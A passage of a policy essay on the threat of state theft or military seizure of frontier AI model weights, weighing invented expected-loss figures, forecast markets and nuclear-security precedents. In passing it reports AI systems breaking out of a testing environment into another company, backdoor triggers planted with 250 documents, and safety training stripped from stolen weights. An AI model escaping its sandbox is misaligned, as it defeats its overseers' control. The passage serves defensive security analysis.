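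**Time is short.** A strict cap on outgoing data could make a theft take months. A thief can accept that delay while models improve slowly, but if AI starts to produce better AI within weeks, the stolen model would be obsolete by the time the theft was complete. Soldiers with access to a running, inadequately protected server could copy the model in about half an hour. The shorter timeline forecasts of November 2026 make this condition more likely than it seemed when the scenario was published.

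Few AI models could be worth a war, but one that promised lasting military dominance might be. Whether a government believes that promise matters more than whether it is true. Frelinger and Mueller argue that states race all-out because they expect the first to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. When a laboratory advertises such an advantage to investors, foreign defence ministries see the claim too.

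A state already at war has less reason to avoid using force, because the main danger of force is that it might start a war. Iran struck Amazon's data centres in the Gulf when it was already at war with the United States. In a war over Taiwan, attacks on AI facilities would seem far less extraordinary than they do now, although a strike on American soil could still widen the fighting.

Even when several of these conditions hold, the threat of retaliation is usually enough reason not to seize a site in a major power. If China sent troops to seize a site in Tennessee, it would risk nuclear war, and the staff might shut down the servers and erase the keys before the troops got in. The troops would be much less likely to leave with a usable model than to get into the building. A state desperate enough to accept the risk of nuclear war would probably choose missiles, which can stop a rival without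 an occupation. It might also move against the chip supply, as the hawks in the scenario propose.

Occupation by a foreign army is more plausible in a small country close to the attacker or to an existing front, if the attacker doubts that the owner's government would fight for the site. A government that uses force against a laboratory on its own territory risks much less, since no foreign power is likely to go to war over a company's rights. A coup leader would have the same advantage, as long as the army obeyed.

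The risk that better security will lead a state to attack a laboratory is not a good reason to keep security weak. Better security makes force more attractive only to a state willing to risk war for the model, and few states would be. Weak security exposes the model to theft by every capable intelligence service, including many that would never consider an attack.

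## Why rare events carry so much weight in threat models

A threat model lists the attackers a defender plans for and what each one wants and can do. Military takeover is on RAND's list, although no army has seized a frontier laboratory. The usual reason for including such events is that a small chance of a very large loss can be worse, on average, than a small loss that is almost certain.

### Expected loss

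That average is called the expected loss. For m possible events, each with a probability p and a loss L, it is

E = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + pₘLₘ

Suppose a laboratory faces these three dangers over one year. All the numbers are invented.

| Event | Chance in a year | Loss each time | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small thefts, such as internal documents or an old model | 20 attempts at 5 percent each | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
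| One top-priority theft of the best model | 5 percent | $100 billion | $5 billion |
| Military takeover | 0.1 percent | $1,000 billion | $1 billion |

Small thefts do the least damage on average, but they are the only ones the laboratory is likely to experience. A top-priority theft has a 5 percent chance of happening in any given year, so in 19 years out of 20 the money spent on preventing it looks wasted. Over ten years, however, the chance of at least one such theft is about 40 percent.

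For the small thefts, the table shows the average number of successes, 20 × 0.05, or one a year. The chance of at least one success, 1 − (1 − 0.05)²⁰, is about 64 percent. The average is the right figure if each theft does new harm, but if all twenty attempts aim at the same file, a second success adds little and the chance of at least one matters more.

The chance of a takeover is the least certain number in the table. If it is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000, takeover costs an average of $10 billion a year and becomes the worst of the three dangers. If it is 1 in 10,000, takeover costs an average of $0.1 billion a year and becomes the least serious. The ranking changes at 1 in 200 and again at 1 in 2,000. Nobody can estimate the chance that precisely, and RAND's scores are far too coarse to help.

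The lack of past seizures is also weak evidence about how likely one is. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and no army has seized a frontier laboratory in the four years since. Even if the annual chance had been 50 percent, four years without a seizure would happen one time in sixteen. If the annual chance were 0.1 percent, a run without seizures would have to last about 2,800 years to be that unlikely.

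### Why the chances change

The formula for repeated attempts assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. But the attempts may all depend on the same unknown factor. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the laboratory has a hidden weakness, which would give each attempt a 10 percent chance of success, and that no attempt can succeed without it. The average chance per attempt is still 5 percent, but the chance of at least one success in twenty attempts drops from 64 to 44 percent.

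Attackers who learn from failure raise the figure instead. If the first attempt has a 1 percent chance of success and each failure adds one percentage point, the chance that at least one of twenty attempts succeeds is 90 percent. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a congressional commission, Lohn (2026) expects AI to make this kind of learning common. Lohn says layered defences break down against an AI that probes continually and learns where the holes are, but calls the danger more hypothetical than realised so far. Defenders can also learn from failed attacks if they notice them.

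A state's interest in stealing a model also changes. In Lohn's view, China had limited reasons to steal American AI until recently, but the leading models now give an advantage in hacking. China could not try Anthropic's restricted Mythos model, so it would have to steal the model to find out what it can do. The developers also hold lists of thousands of unfixed software flaws, so they are attractive targets even to a thief with no interest in weights.

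Other Chinese priorities give the country less reason to steal weights. Lohn argues that China mainly seeks wide adoption by offering free models that are good enough for most uses, while American companies compete to build the most capable model, whatever it costs. Beijing also worries that foreign developers could hide a trigger in a model that makes it misbehave. American researchers have planted such triggers with only 250 documents. That worry probably wouldn't stop an intelligence service from using a stolen model to look for software flaws, but it might keep ministries and the army from using it.

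For a takeover, the chance is a product of two others:

P(takeover) = P(crisis) × P(seizure, given a crisis)

The table's 0.1 percent annual chance of takeover is the product of a 2 percent annual chance of a serious crisis and a 5 percent chance of seizure in that crisis. Both may rise as models become more valuable, because rivals would have more to disagree about and more reason to seize the laboratory in a crisis. If the chance of a crisis doubled to 4 percent and the chance of seizure rose to 25 percent, the annual chance of takeover would be 1 percent, enough to move it to the top of the ranking. The loss from a takeover would probably rise too, because it also depends on the value of the models. If that loss doubled, the expected loss would be twenty times as large. A threat model based on the AI models of 2023 could therefore be badly wrong by 2027, even if it was right when written.

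### What a stolen model is worth

The losses in the table are as uncertain as the probabilities, because they depend on what a thief could do with the weights that it could not do without them.

Anyone who has the weights can remove the model's safeguards. Jeffrey Ladish explains in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024) that his research group removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. A state that keeps its copy secret does less harm than a public leak would, unless someone then steals or leaks that copy.

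*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives a rough measure of how much hacking ability a thief would gain. The UK's AISI and the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, compared Kimi K3, which anyone can download, with the best American models. They switched off the American models' outer safeguards, as a thief could.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Best American models |
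|---|---|---|
| Flaws in the Chrome browser's code turned into full control, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Steps completed in a simulated 32-step attack on a company | 17 on average | 28.5 on average |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two most reliable |

A state's own hackers can make up part of that difference, but the figures suggest that a stolen model would still have been worth having in the summer of 2026.

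The larger fears concern AI research. A rival that steals a model can use it to help build the next one, and METR's estimate that AI had already roughly doubled Anthropic's pace suggests how valuable that help could be. Theft can also make the original developer less careful. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* argues that if a rival can immediately steal a model that greatly speeds up research, its developer can't put much effort into safety without risking its lead. Ladish adds that a government desperate enough to steal a model is unlikely to follow its developer's safety plans. Both arguments seem sound for a model that can do most of a laboratory's research but apply only weakly to a chatbot.

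The thief also needs chips, and China is short of them. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. It estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of about 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, perhaps a third of the country's total, but its range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

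Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has computing capacity equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). If one copy of a frontier model needs a server equivalent to 20 H100s, Horinger could run about 4,000 copies, each working on several tasks at once. That is plenty of capacity for finding software flaws or helping a weapons programme, but far too little to match OpenAI's, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates at about 1.7 million H100s in 2025.

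China could ease its shortage of computing power by renting. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, expects China to own less than 5 percent as much computing power as the United States in 2026, but calculates that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could increase China's total by more than 60 percent. If China stole an American model, it would be unwise to run it on American servers, but it could move ordinary work there and keep its own chips for the stolen model. Russia is worse off than China. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, doubts that Russia could make money by selling access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips to compete with OpenAI on price. Russian intelligence services could still use a stolen model themselves.

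Stolen models also become outdated. Since January 2026 the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points on an index of general ability, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Epoch AI also finds that the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, and at that rate eight points would be nearly seven months. Other estimates mostly fall in or near this range of four to seven months. DeepSeek put its V4 model three to six months behind, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, while CAISI put it about eight months behind. In hacking, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured a gap of four to seven months in the summer, down from six to ten months in 2025, and Epoch found a gap of six to seven months in October.

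A thief's advantage over everyone who uses free models therefore lasts about

g + h − d

months, where g is the lag of open models, h is how long before its release the thief takes the model, and d is how long the copying takes. With g between four and seven months and h at three, an instant theft gives an advantage of seven to ten months. A cap on outgoing data that stretches the copying to 100 days removes between a third and a half of that. Even an imperfect cap can thus reduce the loss as well as the chance of theft.

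The Council on Foreign Relations thinks the small gap between American and Chinese models may be widening, because American companies use their own AI to speed up their work. But the forecasting group Sentinel gave a 73 percent chance that a Chinese model would reach 160 points on Epoch's index, about the level of Claude Fable, by March 2027. Distillation helps keep the gap small. The American think tank CNAS (2026) notes that it uses the victim's computing power instead of the copier's. Once one Chinese company has copied an ability, others can distil it from that company's model.

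A stolen model loses its advantage as it ages, but the damage done with it can last. In seven months, a hacking group could break into power companies and leave hidden access that remains long after the model is obsolete. A model that can do AI research could also help the thief build a better one, as far as the thief's chips allow. For a 2026 model, the likely loss is some months of better hacking and a smaller American lead, which is serious but far less than the trillion dollars in the table. The case for very large losses depends on models that can automate research or design weapons.

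### Which attackers to plan for

The biggest expected loss is not always the best place to spend money. A measure is worth buying if

(reduction in the chance) × L > cost

With the same invented numbers, a security programme that costs $500 million a year saves $2 billion a year on average if it cuts the chance of a top-priority theft from 5 to 3 percent. If the laboratory instead spends that money on guards who cut the chance of a takeover from 0.1 to 0.09 percent, it saves only $100 million a year on average. The laboratory could reasonably leave defence against armies out of that budget, since private guards can do so little to stop them.

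Under the same formula, the programme is worthwhile for the country but not for the company. If the theft costs the world $100 billion but the company $10 billion, the programme saves the company $200 million a year and costs it $500 million. Ladish made this argument in 2024 and guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget. Ladish thought commercial incentives might be enough to reach SL3 or even SL4, but not SL5.

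When Anthropic weakened its commitments, it said this was partly because of how difficult they were to meet. According to Hashim in *America’s sloppiness could boost China’s AI race*, Anthropic employee Holden Karnofsky said that keeping states out would take "extreme" measures, which a company developing AI at high speed did not seem able to adopt any time soon. AI Lab Watch partly agrees. It believes that only SL5 would make very capable models safe from theft, but that even a careful company shouldn't adopt it alone. Instead, the company should be clearly more secure than its competitors, prove it, admit that the situation is bad and try to get the others to move together. This is more demanding than declaring the most capable states out of scope, as Anthropic did for its current safeguards.

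For decades, the American nuclear industry has had to decide which attackers a private company must be able to stop. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes an imaginary attacking force, called the design basis threat, and its *Design Basis Threat* (2007) requires operators to defend against it "with high assurance". The attackers may come in several teams and from several directions. The full details are secret, but Nuclear Engineering International quotes the regulator as calling it "the largest reasonable threat" that a private security force should have to face. The regulator also tests the guards with mock attacks at each power plant at least once every three years.

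The government is responsible for anything larger. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967) exempts operators from having to protect against attacks by foreign states. The exemption dates from a dispute over Turkey Point in Florida, where an opponent of two planned reactors argued that they should be able to survive an attack from Cuba. The commission's *Attacks and destructive acts*, which covers newer kinds of reactor, keeps the exemption.

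This division of labour suits military takeover well, because the armed forces already exist to stop an invasion of the United States and it would make no sense for Anthropic to buy air defences. It suits theft badly, because foreign intelligence services are the most capable thieves of weights and no part of the government guards a private laboratory's network against them. A nuclear operator can leave foreign armies out of its plans because someone else is responsible for stopping them, but usually nobody is responsible for stopping the foreign spies that a laboratory leaves out.

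The nuclear regulator sets one standard for every operator, so none of them loses business by being careful. AI laboratories mostly decide for themselves which attackers to defend against. Lohn proposes specific federal requirements for companies large enough to afford them, and suggests that if Congress won't pass a law, CISA might issue security directives to AI companies, as another agency has done for pipelines and railways. Congress could also demand proof of good security before it helps the companies with energy, water or financing. A sensible standard would probably require the laboratories with the most capable models to stop ordinary state operations, and the government would help them against the top-priority ones.

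### Forecasts of theft

Public forecasts could in principle replace some of the guesses. The few that exist are thin, and each depends heavily on its wording.

Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, has a market titled *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of…*. It resolves to yes only if Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic discloses a cyberattack before 2027 and says it believes that someone stole the weights of a proprietary model. On 9 May 2026 the price implied a 41 percent chance, with 36 traders. Two automated traders gave lower estimates, 18 and about 25 percent, on the grounds that a thief has to succeed and the company then has to announce the theft despite strong reasons not to. If companies disclosed half of all such thefts, a 41 percent chance of disclosure would imply an 82 percent chance of theft, which few of the traders can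 have meant. None of the four companies had made such an announcement by early December.

A second Manifold question, *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights from a…*, runs until 2030. It resolves yes only if governments or other credible sources blame Russians by name and the model took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. It stood at 50 percent with three traders, so the figure is almost meaningless.

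The Metaculus forecasting question *Will the model weights of any AI system developed by a frontier…* covers both thefts and leaks before 2030, but only six people had made forecasts on it. Another Metaculus question, *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July…* (2026), concerns the OpenAI systems that broke out of their testing environment and into another company, Hugging Face. No state is suspected in that case. In September, 14 forecasters gave a 7 percent chance that those systems would be confirmed to have taken any OpenAI weights.

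An older question shows how little one correct forecast proves. In 2022, 57 forecasters gave a 1 percent chance that the weights of Meta's OPT-175B would become public through a leak or hack by the end of the year (Metaculus' *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available* (2022)). That did not happen, but Meta's next language model, LLaMA, leaked about two months after the deadline.

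### When the probabilities are guesses

If the probabilities are guesses, the arithmetic can seem to justify anything. Someone who wants a larger security budget only has to imagine a bigger disaster. Philosophers call an extreme version of this Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises an astronomical reward in return for your wallet. Even if you think the stranger is very unlikely to pay, a large enough promise makes handing over the wallet look like a good bet.

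The objection is strongest when the loss has no upper limit, as in arguments that a stolen model could lead to human extinction. When the loss is limited, tiny chances stop mattering. A one-in-a-billion chance of losing $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output, justifies spending only $100,000. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a takeover is much larger, and American regulators already take smaller chances seriously. They aim to keep the chance of serious damage to a nuclear reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 a year. Armies have also occupied data centres and nuclear plants, so each step of a takeover has some precedent even though the whole does not.

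Anyone who counts rare disasters also has to count those a defence might cause. Suppose the government stations troops at a laboratory and halves the 0.1 percent annual chance of a takeover, which saves $0.5 billion a year in the invented example. If there is also a 0.1 percent chance each year that the troops' own commander seizes the model, causing the same loss, the measure costs $1 billion a year on average and does more harm than good. Advocates of drastic measures often include the savings but leave out this added risk.

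Some measures are worth buying across almost the whole range of guesses about how likely a takeover is. Suppose that dividing the encryption keys between sites and installing an emergency shutdown costs $10 million a year and halves the loss from a takeover. With the invented figures, this pays for itself if the annual chance of a takeover is above 1 in 50,000, so the laboratory can go ahead without knowing whether the true chance is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000.
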